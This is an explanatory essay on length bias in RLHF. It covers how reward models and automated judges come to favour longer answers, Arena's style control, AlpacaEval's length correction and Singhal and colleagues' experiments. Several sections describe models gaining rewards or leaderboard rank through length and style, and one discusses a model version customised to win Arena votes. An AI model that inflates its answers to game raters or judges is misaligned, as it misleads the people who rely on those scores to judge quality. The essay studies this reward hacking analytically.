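# Length bias in reward models and what it shows about evaluators with little time

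## How human ratings train a model, and the argument from length

Length bias is the tendency to judge the longer of two answers as better when it is no better. It became a practical problem in artificial intelligence once developers began to train language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, on people's judgements of the models' answers. This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model trained this way learns the judges' preferences, including ones they would reject if asked.

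Length bias may matter for more than wordy chatbots. A rater (a person who scores or compares AI answers, for pay or as a volunteer) seldom has long to spend on each item, and a preference for longer answers looks very much like the habit of someone with no time to check them. If so, the bias should get worse as AI systems produce work that takes longer to check. The argument is appealing, but several of its steps are open to doubt.

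### What a rater's choice records

A language model starts out as a text predictor that assigns probabilities to the next word, given the words so far. A model trained only to do this is a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF; Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large model that received the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name and then ran on into senators, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Developers fix most of this by training the model further on written examples of questions with good answers. But good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or helpfulness nobody can write down the one correct answer. People find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF starts from these preferences.

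The method is older than today's chatbots. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), raters watched pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the one they liked better. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them, which removed the pair from the data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text and had people pick the best of four answers, partly to make better use of the rater's time, since the rater reads the question only once for all four. OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT established the version of the method that textbooks now teach.

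Raters often see two answers side by side. Some interfaces offer five or eight degrees of preference, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce these to a choice of A or B before training. The choice is also relative, so even if both answers are wrong, training still treats the less bad one as the one to imitate.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, reproduces a pair of replies from PRISM, a public collection of human ratings. A user had asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa in a thirty-three-word reply that also warned that political positions change and recommended checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second reply, perhaps because it was right, because it was cautious,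 or because it looked more complete. We can't tell from the rating alone which of these reasons mattered.

### The reward model

Raters cannot sit beside a training run and judge every answer that comes out of it, so developers build a stand-in for them. They take a language model, remove the final layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number. The result is a reward model: a question and an answer go in, and a score r comes out. To fit the scores to the raters' verdicts, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

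P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A scores 1.7 and answer B scores 1.2. The difference is 0.5, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/(1 + 0.61) is about 0.62, so a rater should choose A 62 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points estimates the chance that one will beat the other. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, scores of 101.7 and 101.2 would also give 62%. A reward of 1.7 therefore has no meaning by itself and does not show that an answer is good.

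Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. For each pair, they compute a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.47 if the rater chose A and 0.97 if the rater chose B. The scores shift more when the model assigned the rater's choice a low probability.

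The reward model can learn to favor length at this point without anyone intending it. Liu and colleagues show that when the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer, training amounts to logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, on the differences between the two answers' features. If raters chose the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and no other feature available to the model helped predict their choices, the best fit would give the longer answer half a point more reward. The weight on length would be the same whether raters wanted length itself or something that tends to come with it.

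### Training against the score

The last step changes the language model itself. It answers a large number of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm alters the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Carried on without restraint, this goes wrong, because the reward model is a reliable guide only to answers of the kind that raters saw. Far enough from those, there is text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise

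r − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

on average over questions and answers. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take the answers that the new model gives, find for each the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the new model and its probability under the starting model, and average. The result is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the new one often gives answers that the old one would hardly ever have given. The number β sets the price of drift. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

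The penalty restrains drift in general, not just changes in length, and it can give little protection against length bias. Suppose that the starting model writes short and long answers equally often, and that the reward model's scores differ only in giving long answers half a point more. The optimal model under this objective multiplies the starting odds of each answer by exp(r/β). With β at 1, it writes the long answer 62% of the time, the same rate at which the raters preferred it. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 148 to 1, and it writes the long answer more than 99% of the time. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known investigation of length in RLHF, used a β of 0.04.

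The 99% is not a forecast, because training runs stop short of the theoretical optimum and actual reward models respond to much besides length. Still, the calculation shows that a mild preference among raters can become nearly constant behavior in the model, even when the reward model reproduces that preference exactly.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and programming, developers also train models against automatic checks of the final answer. Some developers replace the human rater with an automated judge, a language model prompted to choose between two answers. Other methods train the model directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers still use preference training where quality is hard to specify, but that is also where raters have the least to check an answer against.

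### Preference, bias and correlation

People discussing length in RLHF can easily confuse three different facts, and much of their disagreement about what the evidence shows comes from this confusion.

A *length preference* is the observed tendency to choose the longer of two answers, whatever its cause. The South African pair is one instance, since the thirty-three-word answer was chosen over the two-word one. It is not evidence of bias, because the two-word answer was wrong.

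*Length bias* is the part of a length preference that remains between answers of the same quality. To look for it in this example, one could change the short answer to "Cyril Ramaphosa", so that both answers are correct. A rater who still chooses the long one may be responding to its length. But the advice to consult recent sources could also be useful, in which case the long answer is better and the rater has judged well. This problem affects every experiment on length bias, because it is difficult to make an answer longer without adding something to it.

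Researchers therefore differ over what to hold constant. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses "independent of response quality", and lists verbosity, a preference for needless detail or repetition, as a separate fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) holds only correctness constant. It treats a difference in reward as a fault only when the difference comes from length and the answers are equally correct. Such a bias could make a wordy wrong answer score higher than a right one. An advantage of this choice is that correctness can be established, at least for the school mathematics problems used there. But two correct answers can differ a good deal in usefulness, and a reward model that prefers a correct explanation to a correct bare number is not obviously mistaken.

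A reward model shows a *correlation between length and reward* on a particular set of answers when the longer answers in that set get higher scores on average. Singhal and colleagues found strong correlations of this kind, but a correlation can arise without any bias. If most of the short answers in a set are wrong, as "Jacob Zuma" was, a reward model that responded only to truth would score the long ones higher. Conversely, a reward model that is biased towards length may show no correlation on a set in which the longer answers happen to be worse, because the two effects cancel.

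### The argument in six premises

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the core of the argument in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models come to get high scores without doing their tasks well. Raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and models then learn in training to exploit this pattern. The fuller version below adds the steps that this summary leaves implicit and the forecast that people draw from the argument.

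1. Raters favour longer answers.
2. Reward models learn this preference from the raters' choices and strengthen it.
3. Much of the measured gain from RLHF is a gain in length.
4. Length serves raters as a cheap cue, a feature that they can see without checking the answer and that usually goes with quality. It is not their reason for preferring the answer.
5. Raters rely on the cue because they have little time for checking.
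6. Raters will rely on such cues more as AI outputs grow harder to verify.

Premises 1 to 3 can be tested by counting how often raters pick the longer answer, comparing the reward model's preference with theirs, and comparing a model's answers before and after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats it as established that raters tend to select the longer response and that reward models come to use length as a proxy for quality. This covers the first two premises, except for the claim that the preference gets stronger. Even if all three premises are true, the rest of the argument could be false.

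Premises 4 and 5 offer explanations for why raters choose as they do, and counting their choices cannot settle whether either is right. A rater who wants a fuller answer and one who merely assumes that the fuller answer is sounder make the same choice. If a proper check shows that the short answer is just as sound, the second rater should lose interest in length, while the first should still want the extra material. Under premise 5, raters rely on length because of the limited time they have, or are paid for, on each item. If that is right, giving them more time should weaken their preference for longer answers. But a person who cannot read code gains nothing by looking at it longer, so extra time will do little if raters lack skill.

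Premise 6 is a forecast based on an explanation. It concerns the time and skill needed to find out whether an answer is correct, so it could still hold if premise 5 failed. But it would lose its support if premise 4 failed, because if length is what raters want, their choice of longer answers is no evidence of how they will cope with work they cannot check.

There are two main alternatives to this argument. One is that longer answers are often better, because they tend to contain more of what the reader needs, so raters who choose them are judging correctly. The other is that the bias comes from the machine learning rather than the rater, when a reward model learns a strong preference for length from a slight imbalance in raters' choices. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to reward, and they name reward models as the dominant source of the bias.

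The rival explanations and the argument from length could all be partly right. But because the rivals are plausible, a defender of the argument's six premises needs stronger evidence. They must show that people, and not only reward models, prefer longer answers by more than the quality of the answers can explain, and that this preference shrinks when people have the means to check.

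## How strongly people and automated judges prefer longer answers

Raters favour longer answers, so premise 1 is correct. People's preference is moderate. It can decide a close contest between two models but seldom makes a weak model win. At least one widely used automated judge showed a stronger preference. It is harder to establish how much of either preference is bias, because the usual correction for length also removes some credit for real quality.

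### Early evidence from paid raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They had paid raters choose between two summaries of the same post and used the choices for RLHF. They expected length to interfere, so they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but the models still learned to write longer summaries.

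In one of their examples, a twenty-year-old man asks for advice about a first date at the beach. His own summary has 21 words and the trained model's has 28. The model's summary adds two useful details, that the date is tomorrow and that the couple will cycle there, but it also ends with an unnecessary "Thanks!"

Raters preferred the largest trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time. Controlling for length reduced this to about 65%. Length mattered more in a comparison with a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, where it explained about a third of the trained model's advantage.

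Neither figure measures bias, because the raters' task was to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could not read it, and a longer summary can convey more. When raters scored separate qualities, the trained models gained most in coverage, meaning the share of the important information that a summary included. Careless rating is an unlikely explanation, since the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. However, the researchers may have had the same bias toward length.

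Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, looked at a wider range of tasks. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from the original human sources. Crowdworkers saw two texts at a time and scored each from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements.

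The scores rose with length up to a point and then fell. Hosking and colleagues attribute the fall partly to repetition, which became more common as the texts got longer. They plot the pattern but give no figure for its size. The plot still rules out the simplest version of premise 1, that raters just reward more words. Their raters stopped rewarding length when the text began to repeat itself, a fault that anyone can see without looking anything up.

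False statements are harder to see, and the same raters were much worse at finding them. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or with authority, then checked a sample of the texts for errors themselves. When models were given neither instruction, the crowdworkers marked 4% of the texts as containing a factual error, although their instructions told them to consult Wikipedia or Google. The researchers found errors in 20%. For the authoritative texts the figures were 2% and 25%, so a confident tone made the raters more trusting even though the texts contained more errors. The researchers found errors in 12.5% of the cautious texts, and noticed that these also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

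If raters miss most factual errors, a longer text can gain credit for its extra claims and lose little for the false ones, which matters for interpreting the plot of scores against length. The experiment did not vary length on its own, so it does not show how often this happened.

### How Arena separates length from strength

The largest body of evidence comes from volunteers. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced its style control method in *Does style matter?* (2024). The method estimates how much style influences these votes.

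The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that developers use to fit reward models, but applies it to models instead of answers. Each model gets a single number for its strength, which LMSYS fits to the recorded votes. Style control adds a term for length:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + g × z)))

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two models, z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is the weight that voters give to length. The full version has three more terms of the same kind, for headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS estimates the strengths and the weights together. If a model wins mainly when it writes more than its opponent, length explains some of those wins in the fit, and the model's estimated strength is lower.

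To compute z, LMSYS first divides the difference in length between the two answers by the sum of their lengths. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, the ratio is about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, the difference is also 20 tokens, but the ratio is 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the ratio. The post does not define this step, but in statistics normalising usually means rescaling a quantity so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread.

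LMSYS estimated the weight on length at 0.249. When two models are equally strong and use the same formatting, the longer answer therefore has a 1/(1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56%, chance of winning if the length difference is one unit, and a 62% chance if it is two. One unit is equivalent to about 43 points on the Elo scale from chess. How much longer an answer must be to gain one unit depends on the standard deviation, which the post does not report. If the standard deviation were a third, an answer one unit longer would be twice as long as its rival.

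Formatting had much less effect. The weights were 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text, so one more unit of lists would raise the chance of winning only to about 51%. But when LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain lists, so without a term for length, the weight on lists included some of the effect of length.

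A preference of this size changed some models' ranks substantially. The table gives their ranks in August 2024, as LMSYS calculated them. Tied models share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

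After the correction for style, the top model stayed first. Of the three models that had tied for second, two stayed there and the third, the full-sized Grok-2, fell to fifth. Ranks changed more lower down, where many models had similar strengths and a small advantage in style had raised a model several ranks. Before the correction, two small, cheap models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Style explains much of that result, which had puzzled users.

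These models are old, but the preference persists. Scale AI, which supplies training data, runs a similar ranking, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* reports that users strongly prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. GPT-5 Chat, released in 2025, led that ranking. Scale's analysts also controlled for loading time, since people might rate an answer lower if they had to wait for it.

Arena still corrects for style by adding terms to the regression. The tracker LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view for text in October 2026. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model conversations. It found two new biases in these votes, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation,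 and added a term to the regression for each. The search ranking is an exception, which Arena returned to the plain formula in August 2025 because style affected votes there differently.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models and promoted the high Arena rank of one of them, Maverick. The version on Arena differed from the one the public could download. Arena called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), and complained that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, promised to rank the public version too, and changed its rules for developers.

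Arena's statement mentions neither length nor style, although people often cite the episode as a case of a company winning votes with long answers. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the model fell from second place to fifth under style control, but style control corrects for formatting as well as length.

Arena's own analysis points to a mix of style features. *Sentiment Control*, which Arena published later that month, added each answer's emoji count and its tone, as classified by a language model, to the regression. With all the controls applied together, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in rank, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Tone by itself clearly mattered to voters, who chose a very positive answer over a neutral one 64% of the time. The analysis does not isolate length, so the episode is good evidence that style can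 lift a model's rank but weak evidence about length in particular.

### The preference of an automated judge

AlpacaEval tests chatbots with an automated judge instead of human voters. A model answers 805 fixed questions, and the judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In the early 2024 version, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. The judge estimates the probability that the new model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities over all questions is the model's win rate. Any model compared with itself scores 50%.

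*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that length could easily change this score. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%. Telling the same model to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information lowered the rate to 22.9%. Weaker models could also gain from longer answers. Claude 2.1 scored 15.7% with its ordinary answers and 24.4% with wordy ones, which put it well ahead of an older GPT-4 model that answered normally.

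Their correction is a regression like Arena's:

P(m beats b) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley–Terry formula, and θ_m and θ_b are the general strengths of the model and the baseline. In the length term, d is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the weight on length, estimated separately for each model. Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in length adds less. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as 0.96. The last term accounts for some questions being harder than others, where γ_x is the difficulty of question x and ψ is how strongly each model's chances depend on it.

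After fitting the equation to the judge's choices, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero. This removes the length term and leaves an estimate of how often the judge would have preferred the model's answer if both answers had been the same length. They average this estimate over the 805 questions to get the corrected win rate.

The correction removed most of the effect of the instructions, though not all of it:

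| Model and score | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

It also changed the ranking. Commercial models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose, and one GPT-4 version gained 20 places. Openly available models trained with RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues think the developers of these models may have targeted AlpacaEval and exploited its bias toward longer answers.

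The corrected scores agreed better with people. Across 38 models, their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Arena did not yet control for style, so its ranking still reflected any preference its voters had for length. The rise therefore suggests that the judge favoured length more than the voters did, or in cases where they did not, because removing a preference the two merely shared should have made the rankings less alike. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the improvement fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07) and the judge is now an old model.

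A strong length preference in an automated judge does not directly support the argument about hurried raters, because GPT-4 Turbo was not paid per item and so did not have that reason to hurry. It may have learned the preference from human ratings used in its training, but AlpacaEval cannot show where the preference came from.

### What a length control takes away

All these corrections have the same weakness. An analyst who subtracts the effect of length also subtracts any real improvement in quality that comes with it. LMSYS concedes this in its post and gives the example of a model that writes out its reasoning before answering a hard question. The reasoning makes the answer longer and more likely to be right.

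The regression has no term for correctness. If longer answers were right more often, length would get a positive weight even from voters who cared only about correctness, and the corrected ranking would lower a model's score for writing longer answers even when the added length improved them. The weight of 0.249 therefore measures how much voters prefer longer answers, but not how much of that preference is bias.

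The model strengths in the equation solve part of the problem. If one model's answers are always both better and longer than another's, the difference in strength can explain its wins without a length effect. The weight on length comes largely from battles in which a model wrote more than it usually does against that opponent. But its answers in those battles may be longer because they contain more information.

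Adding length to LMSYS's regression reduced the weight on lists by nearly three quarters, which shows how large such a confusion can be. A good measure of correctness or completeness, if one could be added, might reduce the weight on length by a similar share, or by very little. The regression could also understate the preference for length. If models ramble most on questions where they know least, longer answers will tend to contain more mistakes, and voters who like length but dislike mistakes will seem to care less about length than they do.

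Dubois and colleagues found a case in which a simple length correction fails. They cut almost all of a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set scored 3.7% on the original AlpacaEval, as it should, but 25.9% with the correction. Because the truncated answers were both bad and short, the regression used for the correction attributed their losses to length and predicted that answers of normal length would have done far better. Dubois and colleagues added a safeguard that limits the weight on length, which reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

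A randomised trial would avoid much of this trouble, because chance would decide which answers were long. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials. The test that instructed a model to be concise or detailed comes fairly close, since the same model answered the same questions each time. But asking for as much detail as possible changes an answer's content as well as its length, so a judge may have good reason to prefer the result.

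## How reward models learn length, and how much training gain it explains

According to premises 2 and 3, reward models strengthen the raters' preference for length, and much of the measured gain from RLHF comes from longer responses. Both premises were largely correct for the small models that academic researchers could train in 2023. Recent reward models depend on length much less, and some now tend to give correct answers lower scores for being long. The experiments also make it harder to blame length bias on hurried raters, because a strong length effect appeared in data that no person had rated.

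### From a slight tilt to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three public preference datasets, each labelled differently. For WebGPT, paid raters compared paragraph-length answers to general questions. Stack uses technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. For RLCD, a language model wrote both replies to each request, and no human judged them. The model's instructions for one reply included a phrase such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and that reply counts as the worse one.

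They first measured how often the rule "pick the longer answer" agreed with the labels. Then they trained a reward model on each collection, generated eight answers to each question, and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight. A correlation of 0 means that length and reward have no linear relation, and 1 means that reward rises with length in a perfect linear relation.

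| Collection | Source of labels | Labels that favour the longer answer | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of length and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Paid raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Instructions to a language model | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The labels favour longer answers only slightly, yet the reward models' scores follow length closely. The two columns use different units, but the correlations can be roughly converted to percentages. If lengths and rewards both follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the longer of two answers gets the higher reward with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That gives about 76% for WebGPT, 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD. WebGPT's paid raters chose the longer answer 56% of the time, while the reward model trained on their choices did so roughly 76% of the time. The raters and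 the model judged different answers, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

A gap like this can arise even when the reward model makes no mistake about the raters. If length were the only thing it could learn from WebGPT, the best fit would score the longer answer about 0.23 points higher. Unlike the raters, who are inconsistent, the reward model would add those points every time and so rank the longer answer first in every pair. A high correlation therefore shows that the reward model learned little besides length, but the model could still have the strength of the raters' preference for length exactly right.

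The accuracy figures support this reading for WebGPT, where the reward model matched the labels only about six percentage points more often than the rule of picking the longer answer did. The reward model beat that rule by 10 points on Stack and 17 on RLCD, so it had clearly learned more than length there.

### Why length crowds out other features

To see how the reward models came to depend on length, Singhal and colleagues tracked each model's confidence in the label of every training pair over five passes through the data. They defined confidence as the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, so a large positive number means a confident, correct prediction and a large negative number means a confident, wrong one. They averaged confidence over the last four passes, leaving out the first because its scores were noisy.

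Even after repeated training, the reward model's confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs, so it could hardly tell the two answers apart. On the small share of pairs where it was confident, its ranking followed length. In these pairs, the label usually favoured the longer answer when the model was right and the shorter one when it was wrong. The pattern was clearest in WebGPT.

These confident mistakes are better evidence for premise 2 than the correlations are. A reward model that had correctly learned that raters pick the longer answer 56% of the time would rarely make a confident prediction because of length. The reward models' predictions were confident and often wrong, so the models exaggerated the preference for longer answers in some pairs.

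Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small number of easy examples, in which the longer answer is also the preferred one, may have too much influence on training. This is plausible. A small model may not recognise that one answer is better because it corrects a mistake about eyesight, or that another is better because its code runs. Each of these advantages also appears in few pairs, while length can be compared in every pair.

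One of their experiments only partly supports this explanation. They trained new reward models on about half of the data, choosing the pairs on which an earlier model had shown low confidence. If the easy pairs were the whole cause, the correlation should have mostly disappeared. It fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Reward models evidently learn the length pattern from the harder pairs too.

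They also balanced the data. They sorted pairs by how much longer the preferred answer was, in steps of ten tokens, and dropped pairs until each difference in favour of the longer answer had an equal number of opposite cases. Length by itself then no longer helped to predict the label. The three collections reacted very differently:

| Collection | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
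|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing the training data by length removed the reward model's length correlation but left its accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. On Stack, the reward model kept a fair part of its accuracy without relying on length. Surprisingly, the RLCD reward model still gave longer answers higher scores after the researchers balanced its training data.

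Later theory suggests how this can happen. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises work by Moya and colleagues on training language models directly on preference pairs. They trace reliance on an irrelevant feature to two properties of the data: preferred answers may have more of the feature on average, and the feature may correlate with real quality. Balancing removes the average difference in length but can leave length correlated with quality.

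A further experiment by Singhal and colleagues shows that the raters' choices did not make such a strong correlation inevitable. They kept the original pairs and their labels, and added new pairs, equal to a quarter of the data, that matched an answer to the question with an answer to a different question. The relevant answer counted as better even if the original label had been against it. The correlation fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, and accuracy did not fall. The new pairs had given the reward models clearer examples of something other than length to learn from.

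### Raters or learning

These results make the strongest case for the view that length bias comes from machine learning and tells us little about people. If that view is right, premises 4 to 6 explain a habit that raters barely have. The simplest evidence for the view is RLCD, whose labels favor longer responses more than those of the other two collections. A shortage of time cannot explain this preference, because no human raters produced the labels.

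The comparison is imperfect, though, because the collections cover different tasks and the RLCD replies average only 45 tokens, against 169 for WebGPT. A language model told to be unhelpful may also write a shorter reply because it leaves out the help, in which case the longer reply would deserve its label as the better one. RLCD shows that a length preference can arise without raters, but it doesn't rule out that raters have one too.

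In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built reward models on three different language models and trained each on the same collection of human choices from the AI company Anthropic, which covers how helpful and how harmless a reply is. The correlation between length and reward was 0.39 for the reward model built on BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Some of the difference could come from the answers that each reward model scored, but the starting model probably matters too.

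Shen and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which length can affect the scores because raters tend to prefer longer answers or because the reward model learns a shortcut. They think both happen, but the diagram cannot show how much each contributes, and their experiments do not try to measure it.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports on a standard reward model trained on about 80,000 pairs that, according to the paper, contained no explicit preference for length. The model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. The paper attributes this to the Bradley–Terry training objective, which it describes as prone to capturing simple patterns. That may be right, but the correlation alone does not prove it, because longer answers could be better on average in the test set, and training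 data with no overall preference for length can still link length to quality.

There is also good evidence that whether a reward model favours longer answers depends on its training data. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's judgements of harmlessness. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and a language model trained against it did not write longer answers. They point out that a short reply, such as a refusal, is often the harmless one. If the training method itself made reward models favour length, this one should have favoured it too.

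Training data in other fields can also favor either longer or shorter answers. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examined three datasets used to train reward models for answers about images. The longer answer was preferred in 67.8% of pairs in one dataset, 59.8% in another and 31.5% in the third, POVID. Reward models trained on POVID learned to associate irrelevant descriptions with bad answers, a shortcut that might lead them to penalize extra text.

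The labels and the task probably determine whether a reward model favours long or short answers, while the learning process strongly affects how much. The WebGPT raters contributed only a modest preference for longer answers, 56 to 44, so the trained model's behaviour is an inflated measure of how superficially they judged.

The objection also has more force now than in 2023, because many labels no longer come from people, and a reward model trained on an automated judge's choices is at best indirect evidence about people. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), an analysis of a stylistic habit in research papers, notes that two widely used open collections, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, take their labels from automated judges of about GPT-4's level. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 still use human raters.

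### Splitting the reward gain

Premise 3 concerns the language model that developers train against the reward model. In their main experiments, Singhal and colleagues found that this training raised the reward on all three collections and also made the answers longer. To see how much of the rise came from length, they compared the rewards for answers of similar length from before and after training. They called the result the non-length reward gain.

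The calculation sorts all the answers into buckets by length, each 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, it takes the average reward after training minus the average reward before. It then averages these differences, giving more weight to buckets that contain more answers:

Non-length reward gain = Σ (n_b / N) × (after_b − before_b)

Here n_b is the number of answers from both models in bucket b, and N is the number across all buckets. Dividing this gain by the total rise in reward gives the share of the rise that does not come from a shift to longer answers.

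A made-up case with two buckets shows how it works. Each model writes 100 answers:

| Bucket | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Long | 20 | 2.0 | 80 | 2.1 |

The average reward is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 2.0, or 1.20, before training and 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 2.1, or 1.92, afterwards, a rise of 0.72. But short answers gained only 0.2 and long ones 0.1. Each bucket holds 100 of the 200 answers, so the non-length reward gain is the simple average of the two, 0.15, or about 21% of the total. The other 79% came from writing long answers more often.

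The results for the three collections were as follows:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share of the rise | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, the trained model wrote answers more than twice as long as before, and answers of a given length scored almost no better. On Stack, about half of the gain in reward was unrelated to length. One reason may be that the starting answers were already close to the length limit, so the model had little room to raise its reward by writing more. Technical questions may also give a reward model more to learn than length alone.

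The 2.0% is less precise than it looks. After training, the WebGPT answers were so much longer that few length buckets contained the answers from both models that the calculation requires. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three times the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15.1% on WebGPT and 56.5% on Stack, but fell to 19.1% on RLCD. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

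Like Arena's length control, the measure does not separate padding from improvement. One WebGPT question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet can separate. Before training, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, it gave the correct answer, iron nails and aluminium nails, followed by a paragraph about the other options. The new response also included the false claim that a magnetic force between the two metals would drive them apart. Because this response falls in a bucket of much longer answers, the calculation attributes the usual reward difference between the two buckets to length, even though the answer also changed from wrong to right. The shares attributed to length therefore describe how the score rose and do not measure how much of the improvement was illusory.

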